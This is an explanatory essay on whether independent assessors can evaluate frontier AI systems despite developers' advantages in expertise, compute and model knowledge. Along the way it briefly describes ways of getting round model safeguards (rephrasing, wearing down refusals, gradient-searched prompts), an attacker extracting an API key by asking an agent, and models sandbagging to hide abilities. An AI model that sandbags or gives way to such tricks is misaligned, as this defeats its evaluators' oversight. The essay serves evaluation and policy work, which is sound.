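# Can Outsiders Assess Frontier AI? The Argument from Developers' Expertise and Compute

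## What is the argument against independent assessment, and who makes it?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, together with the software around it. Its developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to name the best-known. When a developer judges whether its system and precautions are safe enough, as every developer must, it is making a self-assessment. An independent assessment is an examination of the system or the company by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did. These assessors work for private firms, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own.

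Governments are deciding whether to require developers to accept independent assessment. One objection, the asymmetry argument, is that developers have more specialists, more computing power (compute) and a better understanding of their own models than anyone else, so an outside examination would be too shallow to be worth requiring.

### What an assessment involves

Developers usually assess a model in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. An internal team first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If the model does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside assessor can take part in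 either stage or check the reasoning afterwards.

The capability tests are called evaluations. For biology, an evaluation might consist of questions about the laboratory steps where experts think an amateur weapon-maker would get stuck. For hacking, it might be a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A high score is evidence of ability, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, which includes prompting, giving the model tools, and training it further. Testers often want a "helpful-only" version, which answers every request, including harmful ones, because refusals would hide what the model can do. A more expensive method is adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers deliberately train the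 model to be dangerous to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

Testing safeguards is a different job, in which the tester tries to get round a system's protections, perhaps by rephrasing a forbidden question, wearing down the model's refusals over a long conversation, or writing a chemical compound in unusual notation. Results depend heavily on the tester's skill and patience. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even expert teams can miss a method of attack, and that the worst attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

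An assessor can also review the developer's own risk report without using the model. The reviewer traces each safety claim back to its evidence and assumptions and looks for bad inferences, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof of safety, or drawing a conclusion that holds only if attackers are unskilled. However, documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what the company actually runs. Replication, in which the assessor re-runs the developer's tests, partly avoids this problem. It requires a near-identical copy of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and a full replication takes a lot of time and compute.

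How much of this an outsider can do depends on access. Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs. Deep access may also include the model's reasoning traces, versions without safeguards, the model's internals, company documents or staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations so far have tested snapshots of a model through an API, an interface for sending requests over a network, without sight of the developer's live internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers do share non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the people behind that paper work for organisations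 that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the matter, but the point about contracts is easy to check because OpenAI has published extracts from its own.

### How functional safety handles independence

Engineers in older industries also had to choose between knowledgeable insiders and detached outsiders as assessors, and they wrote their answer into standards for functional safety. This discipline makes safety-related systems work correctly or fail safely. A typical system is a pressure sensor, controller and valve that together shut down a vessel before it bursts. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and many sectors have derived their own standards from it.

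IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how dependable they have to be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. According to Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a function that acts less than once a year may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100 at SIL 1, and between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at SIL 4. Someone then has to carry out a functional safety assessment to judge whether the system has achieved its level.

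Who may carry out the assessment depends on the stakes. In the draft text of the first edition, IEC (1997), the required independence rises with the consequences of a failure for the planning of a system and its later life. For design and building, it rises in the same way with the safety integrity level (SIL).

| Step on the scale | By consequence of failure | By safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor | Minimum where the design is novel, complex or unfamiliar |
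|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Minor injury | SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| | Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| | Several deaths | SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Highest | Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The 1997 draft let a company use a less independent assessor if it gave its reasons. The second edition, from 2010, uses firmer labels. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a vendor's guide that reproduces the 2010 table, lists the entries as "minimum required" or "insufficient". At SIL 4, only an independent organisation is acceptable.

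The right-hand column matters most for AI. Lack of experience with similar designs, complexity, novelty of design or technology, and a lack of standardised features push towards *more* independence. The asymmetry argument uses much the same facts (the technology is new, complicated and poorly understood outside the firms that build it) to support less. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted the IEC table for the US government's mine-safety research when programmable electronics were an emerging technology in mining. It kept those factors and added two, a higher required SIL and the lack of a service history.

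The drafters took the insiders' advantage in knowledge into account. The 1997 text requires assessors to be competent, and it requires more rigorous scrutiny of their competence the more novel the design is. It also gives them access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment, so they have a right to draw on what the insiders know.

The case for independent assessment is that people tend to confirm their own work. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says independence protects against "self-confirmation bias" as well as technical error. Intertek sells independent assessments, so readers might discount its view, but OpenAI gives nearly the same reason for inviting outsiders in.

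Under IEC 61508, an "independent organisation" need not be another company, which favours developers. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces IEC guidance that a firm may be able to use an internal body if it is skilled in risk assessment and separate in management and resources from the people responsible for development. Sammarco and Fries likewise count a separate division or subsidiary as a "third party". A developer could therefore claim that a well-separated internal safety team already satisfies the rule, and the Frontier Model Forum does leave room for internal assessors who are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the main tests. Such a team would still ultimately report to the same chief executive and board as the development team, so it would not meet the definition of independent assessment given at the start.

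Carmakers use a similar ladder. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and the independence of reviewers from I0 to I3, with stricter independence at higher ASILs. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* gives the definitions:

- I0: the review is advisable, and if the company does one, someone other than the author should do it.
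- I1: someone other than the author has to do it.
- I2: the reviewer has to come from a different team, with a different direct superior.
- I3: the reviewer has to come from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

That article is a machine translation from Chinese, so its wording is approximate, but the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, also describes independence "graded by ASILs". Even I3, the strictest level, allows the assessor to come from another department of the same carmaker.

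None of this binds frontier AI developers. IEC 61508 assumes that someone has specified a safety function in advance, such as "close the valve above this pressure", and a chatbot that can discuss virology has no equivalent. The standard is still a relevant precedent on the question of principle, because engineers who took the problem seriously made the degree of independence depend on how bad a failure could be.

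### What developers promise

Developers' own frameworks for managing severe risks make the amount of outside testing conditional, as wording collected by Charnock and colleagues shows. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the same phrase about external evaluations. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible".

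A scale like the IEC's bases its requirements on the severity of harm, so someone outside the project can work out what it requires. "As appropriate" leaves that decision to the developer. "When available and feasible" is more specific because it names supply and practicality as the constraints, but OpenAI still decides when they apply. The Frontier Model Forum moves slightly towards a risk-based scale. It suggests that checking the developer's own work may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near or past one "might benefit" from tests by independent methods as well. This is a recommendation among members and sets no minimum.

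Developers' obligations now also go beyond these promises, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and Illinois's SB 315 both contain requirements to use outsiders.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the asymmetry argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. **Expertise.** Developers employ more people who are good at building, eliciting and testing frontier AI systems than any outside assessor does.
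2. **Compute.** The most informative tests need computing power and infrastructure that outside assessors do not have.
3. **Model knowledge.** Developers know how they trained a model, what they changed along the way and where it behaves oddly, and an outsider cannot learn this in the time available.
4. **Intermediate conclusion.** An independent assessment would therefore be shallow: it would miss dangers that the developer can find and add little that the developer does not already know.
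5. **Final conclusion.** Governments should therefore not require independent assessment, and a developer's self-assessment should count instead.

The premises are factual claims, and each is probably true to some degree, but it takes evidence to establish how large each gap is and for which kinds of work. Developers plainly lead in machine-learning engineering, but not obviously in virology or nuclear weapons design. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise for "highly specialized or classified areas". The compute gap seriously hinders adversarial fine-tuning but hardly affects reading a risk report.

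Outsiders' lack of knowledge about a model is an odd premise for this argument, because the developer controls access to that knowledge. When a company withholds its training records and then points to assessors' ignorance, part of that ignorance is the result of its own decision. Some withholding is reasonable, because weights and training methods are valuable and attract thieves, and a detailed description of a safeguard helps people defeat it. But these security concerns call for secure ways of sharing. They do not show that outsiders who had the records would fail to understand them.

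The next step, from gaps in expertise and compute to the conclusion that outside assessment is shallow, assumes that examining a system takes roughly the resources that building it took. That is not true in functional safety. Lundteigen describes a typical assessment as a few days of preparation by one or two people and a visit of one or two days, in which they spot-check the main documents and question staff. By the standard of the asymmetry argument that is very shallow, yet industry relies on it. Those assessors, however, check against a detailed written standard based on decades of accidents, and the Frontier Model Forum is right that no technical standards exist yet for frontier capability evaluations. Without such a standard, assessors have to rely more on their own judgement, and that is where the expertise premise has the most force.

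Even if the intermediate conclusion holds, it does not follow that governments should require nothing. Someone who accepts every premise could equally conclude that the law should make developers supply compute, documents and staff time to assessors, or that governments should pay to train assessors. The argument against requiring assessment needs a further claim, that shallow assessment does harm or is not worth the money, staff time, delay and exposure of sensitive information it involves. It might do harm if a thin report from a respected outsider falsely reassured ministers. Both objections are reasonable, but they need separate support because neither follows from the premises about expertise and compute.

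The last clause, that self-assessment should count instead, holds only if developers, who know more, report what they know accurately even when doing so would lose them money. Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework" because the practice has a poor record in other industries. This objection is about incentives, so it would stand even if the developers' engineers were much better than anyone else's.

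### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

The argument has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version holds that governments should never require independent assessment, because outsiders will always be too far behind. The moderate version holds either that governments should not require it yet, because there are too few capable assessors, or that they should require it only in part, because outsiders can usefully review some things but not test others. The moderate version assumes only that the gaps between developers and outsiders are large now, not that they are permanent.

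The Frontier Model Forum gives the clearest statement of the moderate version and includes all three premises. On model knowledge, it says that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but "do not replace" them. On expertise, it says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that people who combine elicitation skill with deep domain knowledge "remain scarce". On compute, it says that comprehensive replication imposes real costs.

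The Forum's conclusion is much weaker than "do not require it". The Forum expects outside assessment to matter more as models become more capable, and it credits independent methods with finding risks that are "invisible to internal evaluation frameworks", which contradicts the stronger reading of the intermediate conclusion. It also explicitly leaves assessment for regulatory compliance out of the report's scope. But it still leaves outside assessment to developers' discretion, to be used "where appropriate" and at the times and depths they judge most useful. A legal requirement would remove that discretion.

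One developer, OpenAI, relies directly on the compute and expertise premises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It discusses gpt-oss, two models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI published for anyone to download and modify. The company wanted to know whether a malicious group could fine-tune them to be dangerously capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI ran the adversarial fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results, because such experiments need infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". It argued that independent tests probably could not have shown the worst case.

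So OpenAI used the asymmetry to replace one kind of outside work with a lighter kind, and it hopes to do the same in other situations where access or infrastructure makes outside testing impractical. This is the *only in part* version in practice. The example is also evidence against the claim that outsiders without compute have little to add. Over several weeks, the reviewers read the test records and sent recommendations, and OpenAI reports that their feedback changed the final fine-tuning process. This is OpenAI's own account of a review it commissioned, though it did record which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

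The same post shows how hard it is to keep the developer's influence out of this kind of arrangement. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Assessors must submit their publications to OpenAI for written approval, and the contracts treat findings about unreleased models as confidential by default. OpenAI presents the approval as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. That may be all it is in practice, but readers of the published reports can't tell.

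People who want much more outside scrutiny accept part of the moderate case. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, which differ in how much the auditor must take the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and regard the two highest as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also rank the shortage of competent auditors among the most urgent problems. They disagree with the Frontier Model Forum mostly about how to respond to that shortage. They want audits to start now at the achievable level while more auditors are trained and methods improve, and the Forum wants the developer to decide case by case.

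In these statements, neither OpenAI nor the Forum makes the strong version of the argument, that governments should never require independent assessment, and OpenAI calls such work "critical". Company positions have also changed since then. In 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to host embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access close to an employee's. A company or trade association may have taken the strong position when lobbying over a particular bill, and that position would be unlikely to appear in a technical report or corporate blog post. But it would be wrong to attribute it to the industry without a quotation.

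The *not yet* form of the argument relies on a present shortage, so its proponents should say when that shortage would end, for instance by giving a number of qualified assessors or a kind of test that assessors would have to show they can run. Neither the Forum nor OpenAI does this.

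## What do developers know that outside assessors do not?

An assessment draws on several kinds of knowledge, and developers clearly lead in only some of them. The asymmetry argument instead treats expertise as a single quantity that developers have more of. Where developers are furthest ahead, much of their advantage consists of facts they could share with outside assessors.

### Who knows what

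Elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, is the closest of these to a craft. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the first year of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes five methods: changing the prompt, adding tools, training the model further, adjusting settings such as how random the answers are, and looking for ways round the safeguards. Developers are probably better at this, since their staff practise on every model the company trains and remember what worked on the last one. But AISI called it an open scientific question how far any evaluation can bring out a model's full abilities, and that applies to a developer's own tests too. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that clever prompting can reveal abilities that the developer did not expect, or had tried to keep out.

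People with this skill also move from developers to outside assessors. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and in late 2025 METR hired Tom Cunningham, an economist whose previous job was at OpenAI.

Developers have an almost total advantage over outside assessors in knowing how a particular model was built and trained. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assessor may want to read these traces for signs of trouble. How far to trust them depends on whether the model could do the same reasoning silently, and on whether the company trained the traces to look legible, which could make them a poor guide to what drives the model. An assessor cannot settle either question by querying the model. When METR assessed four developers in early 2026, it received details of the models' architecture, from which it concluded that the most capable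 ones could not do long reasoning silently. The companies also stated that they had not deliberately trained the traces to look legible, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A little information from the developers resolved much of this uncertainty, though METR had to take the companies' word on the training.

Developers also know their own internal systems, such as who can use an unreleased model and what software monitors it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine these systems because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. Outsiders start without this knowledge but can learn fast. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security software that Anthropic uses on its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is one project, described by the people who did it, but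 it is evidence against the claim that outsiders cannot learn enough about a developer's systems in the time available.

Outside assessors often know more than developers about the subjects being tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that developers may lack data or expertise in highly specialised or classified areas. AISI says that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national-security information in their tests, and that working out how an AI system could lead to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, some company staff can get security clearances, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and, for the most sensitive material, impossible. They also warn against overrating clearances, because much of the work of building biology evaluations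 needs none. For example, a test can measure how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods.

It is harder to tell whether developers or outsiders know more about how to get meaningful test results. The methods include comparing the model with human experts or novices, checking an automatic marker against human marks, and keeping the tasks that testers use for elicitation separate from the tasks they score. Outsiders have published a good deal about these methods. AISI built Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and METR released Hawk, a platform for running them at large scale. Developers may have better methods that they keep to themselves. But AISI thought the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe, so whoever leads has not advanced far.

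### How many outside assessors are there?

Few people outside the developers can do this work. METR is a reasonable example of the shortage because it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It had around 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays Barnes's interview with Business Insider. She said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a lack of talent rather than money.

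METR's funding has grown. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, brought together about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A year later METR was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is more than four times its share of the 2024 grant, although these are promises that may cover several years.

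METR pays well for a non-profit. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates, and Business Insider found METR advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". At $450,000 a year, $71 million would cover more than 150 researcher-years of salary, before computing and other costs. METR has 35 people, so this fits Barnes's statement that money is no longer the main constraint.

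METR gave its donors a more optimistic account. In its report for March to June 2026, it credited "strong interest from candidates" and said it had hired excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes. Both accounts were written to persuade an audience, and they could both be true. Perhaps many able newcomers apply, but few people who can already lead an assessment of a frontier system do. If so, the shortage will ease only as fast as the newcomers gain experience.

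Donors have also raised their support for other non-profits. Epoch AI, whose tests include the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, received $22.7 million in general support from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with a grant of $8.5 million in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Private firms and public testing bodies also add to the supply. Still, METR's hiring trouble is good evidence for the *not yet* form of the asymmetry argument.

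Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an assessor who needs repeat business from developers has a reason to produce favourable results. METR avoids the most direct form of this conflict of interest. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and *METR*, its fundraising page on Every.org, says it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But developers give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for use, and METR would struggle to do its tests if they stopped.

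### Missing skill or missing access?

Outsiders would miss some dangers even if developers gave them everything they asked for, because nobody yet knows how to bring out a model's full abilities, and 35 people cannot examine every new model in depth. Other failures come from conditions that the developer sets.

Time is the plainest example. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the outside assessor Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In AISI's first-year scheme, the lightest tier of testing consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. AISI says this tier has low accuracy and gives low confidence that the testers have seen the model's most advanced abilities. In the most thorough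 tier, which takes several weeks, subject experts probe the model at length, and there may also be studies with human volunteers. AISI has probably become faster since then, but on that schedule, less than a week would have been enough only for the automated tests, however good the testers were.

For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said afterwards that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

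### How limited access hides dangers

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. An assessor who has too little of any of these can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative).

An assessor with no special access has to test the product that the public can buy. Its safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests may keep the assessor from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result. The assessor's findings also come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

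Black-box access before release lets outside assessors test a model before the public can use it. Some developers also share reasoning traces, which help because a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model could not solve the problem, refused to, or deliberately underperformed. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which developers or users could prompt or train a model to hide specific abilities, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

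Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do, which is why testers want a helpful-only version and why AISI counts getting round safeguards as part of elicitation. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 questions about making a pathogen and refuses the rest. Its score of 5% reflects its willingness to answer as much as its knowledge. An assessor can spend days finding ways past the refusals, or the developer can supply a helpful-only version and switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The assessor can then measure ability on the helpful-only version and test the safeguards on the normal one. The ability matters even if the safeguards look strong, because someone may later get round them or steal the weights. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggest testing some closed models as if the developer were going to publish their weights.

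Black-box testing still has a statistical weakness, because the assessor learns only from the answers that happen to come up. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an assessor who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

The assessor would need to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of getting the answer at least once. After release, a million such requests would produce it about 100 times.

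Grey-box access gives the assessor some view of the internals, and one useful item is the log-probabilities. A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(last token, given all the others)

An assessor who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce a known dangerous answer, however rare that answer is. The result is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives the dangerous content, since it could express the same content in other words.

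White-box access is full access to a model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), its gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Gradients show how small changes to an input would alter the output, so software can use them to search systematically for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. Fine-tuning helps to expose hidden ability. If a model fails a test and then passes it after a little extra training, it probably had most of the ability already. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that testers need to be able to fine-tune a model if the public will be able to.

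Developers know what training data they used, the settings in which they will run the model, its safeguards, and the results of their own tests. This information helps assessors decide where to look. For instance, if a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, an outsider needs to know whether the company tested a version fine-tuned for hacking or one that tends to refuse.

With more time, assessors can design tests for the particular model, find faults in them and rerun them. This also reduces false positives, in which a badly built test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so developers benefit too. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

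Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels (AL) and match these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the EU Code that the level is meant to match | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
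| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The match is the authors' reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. Under that reading, a developer could meet the "best practice" standard while showing the assessor only inputs and outputs, which leaves the statistical weakness in place. However, the scale requires more as the stakes rise, as the functional safety tables do.

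### How much an assessor must take on trust

Access levels describe what an assessor receives, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident anyone can be in the assessment's conclusion. An assessor with white-box access could run excellent tests and still rely on the company's word that the model on the test server is the one customers will use.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and also considers risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any materially significant deception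 by the company. Nobody can yet reach AAL-3 or AAL-4.

At the levels of this scale that auditors can reach today, a dishonest developer could probably mislead them, which limits the case for outside assessment. But the public has even less protection against dishonesty when developers assess themselves.

Even an auditor who learns a great deal may not be able to pass it on. Anthropic has three tiers of outside assessment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays an October 2026 TechCrunch report. Assessors at the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only assessor at the top tier, has access close to an employee's, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only material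 in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Even so, the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions to a later report covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders this much access. A malicious assessor could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can let an expert work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, and that white-box access, without safeguards, makes it easier to tamper with a model or steal its weights. An assessor who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

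Thieves also target assessors. The clearest example is METR, which on 31 August 2026 disclosed two incidents from earlier that year (METR, 2026). The first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put the server on the public internet behind a Google login, but the app on it, written largely by an AI coding tool, had a flaw that silently disabled the login. An attacker found the app and, by asking one of the agents, obtained its API key (the password that lets software use a model on METR's account).

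The attacker used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. It was also not paying for the credits, so it got no bill that might have alerted it to the theft, and at the time it had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

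The second incident, in May, should worry METR's partners more. Hackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to frontier models, scanned METR's public services and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. In the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, and a bug could have let an outsider read unpublished evaluation data there. METR had also mistakenly stored some sensitive data from private models in that database. A security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

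The stolen key gave access only to models that any customer can use, and no developer's secrets appear to have leaked. But sensitive material still ended up where a stranger could in principle have read it, even though METR had obtained a security certification before the incidents. METR investigated this itself, with help from a security firm it hired, and concluded that nobody had read the material. It shared its account with several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes at their suggestion.

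The incidents show that a small assessor can be a weak point, which is a good reason to control what it holds. They are a weaker reason to refuse deep access altogether, because a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let METR test the model there.

### How developers could share more safely

The main technical proposal is structured access, in which the assessor uses selected grey-box and white-box tools through an interface and never receives the weights. The developer can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each assessor to the access the job requires, and log every file they open. Contracts can add confidentiality duties and rules for the tests. For the most sensitive material, Charnock and colleagues point to reading rooms on the company's premises, escorts and background checks, which other industries use routinely. Brundage and colleagues would let only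 part of an audit team see certain documents, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and would have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to show anyone outside the company.

Assessors also have to protect confidential information and their own systems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, shortened the life of its credentials and added spending alerts where it could. Some remedies depend on the developers, who issue the keys. The theft would have cost far less if the March key had had a spending cap.

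These measures take staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may have few people who know how to set them up, and that those people may be busy. They suggest a dedicated liaison for each assessment, and shared standards so that the two sides do not have to negotiate every detail each time. One such standard, AEF-1, to which METR staff contributed, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access.

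Charnock and colleagues also reason that, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. This inference is weak because voluntary assessments show that companies find the present, mostly shallow, access worthwhile, but are little evidence about deeper access, where companies have greater secrets at stake and must do more to guard them.

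Cryptographic tools might eventually ease that problem. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer in which an assessor's test could run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a fact about its model, such as what data went into it, without revealing anything else. Both are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use on the largest systems. For now, an assessor who needs to see the most sensitive material has to work on the developer's equipment, as METR's six researchers do at Anthropic, using laptops and office space the company provides.

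## How much compute does an outside assessment need?

The compute gap is the easiest of the three to measure, because compute has a price. Developers have far more compute than any outside assessor, but they use it mainly to train models and serve customers, and testing a finished model usually takes much less. But a few kinds of test need so much compute that the asymmetry argument's second premise fully holds for them.

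### Training and testing

To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text and practice tasks and adjusts its weights after each batch. Laws measure this work in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so $1 billion is only a rough figure for a frontier run today.

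A tester only has to run the finished model, which takes about two operations per token for every weight the model uses. Suppose a model uses 500 billion weights per token and needs a million tokens to work through one test task. That test takes about 10¹⁸ operations, so the compute in a 10²⁶-operation training run would cover 100 million such tests. Developers do not publish the size of their models, so these figures are rough assumptions, but even if each test took ten times as many operations, the same compute would cover 10 million tests.

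Prices also support this. The technology site VentureBeat planted faults in a real program and had four models try to repair them as agents, working through many steps and using software tools. Each model made 15 attempts. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that these cost about $89 in total on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, and $29 on Claude Opus 5.5, or roughly $6 and $2 an attempt. So $10 is a generous estimate for a short agent run.

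### Work that needs little compute

An assessor who reviews a safety argument, interviews staff or reads logs needs time more than compute. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they could interview staff and see data on training and compute, as well as results from unreleased models. Anthropic had already paid for the compute behind those results.

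If the four worked on it full time, they spent 44 researcher-weeks. At the base salaries METR advertises, that time would have cost between about $210,000 and $380,000. This is expensive, but a developer's larger data centres give it no advantage in this kind of work.

Reading logs can replace testing that requires a lot of compute. Developers' staff and customers run models an enormous number of times, and the logs show how the models behaved on real tasks. An assessor who can search a million recorded runs gets the benefit of a million tests without using the compute to generate them. Another AI model can review the logs first and flag suspicious cases for a person to check. The obstacle is access, because the developer owns the logs and some contain customers' private data.

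### Work that needs a lot

Long agent tasks cost far more than short ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 a run, including the cost of their experiments, on a single research task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using more than $220,000 of compute in total. Epoch AI could afford this, which was about 1% of the grant it received the following month, but few assessors could pay for such a test on every new model.

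The speedrun test also shows why a single run is rarely enough. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up the training, but METR checked carefully and found that the gains were random noise. Two newer models made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. To tell gains that small from noise, a tester has to repeat the measurement, which uses more compute.

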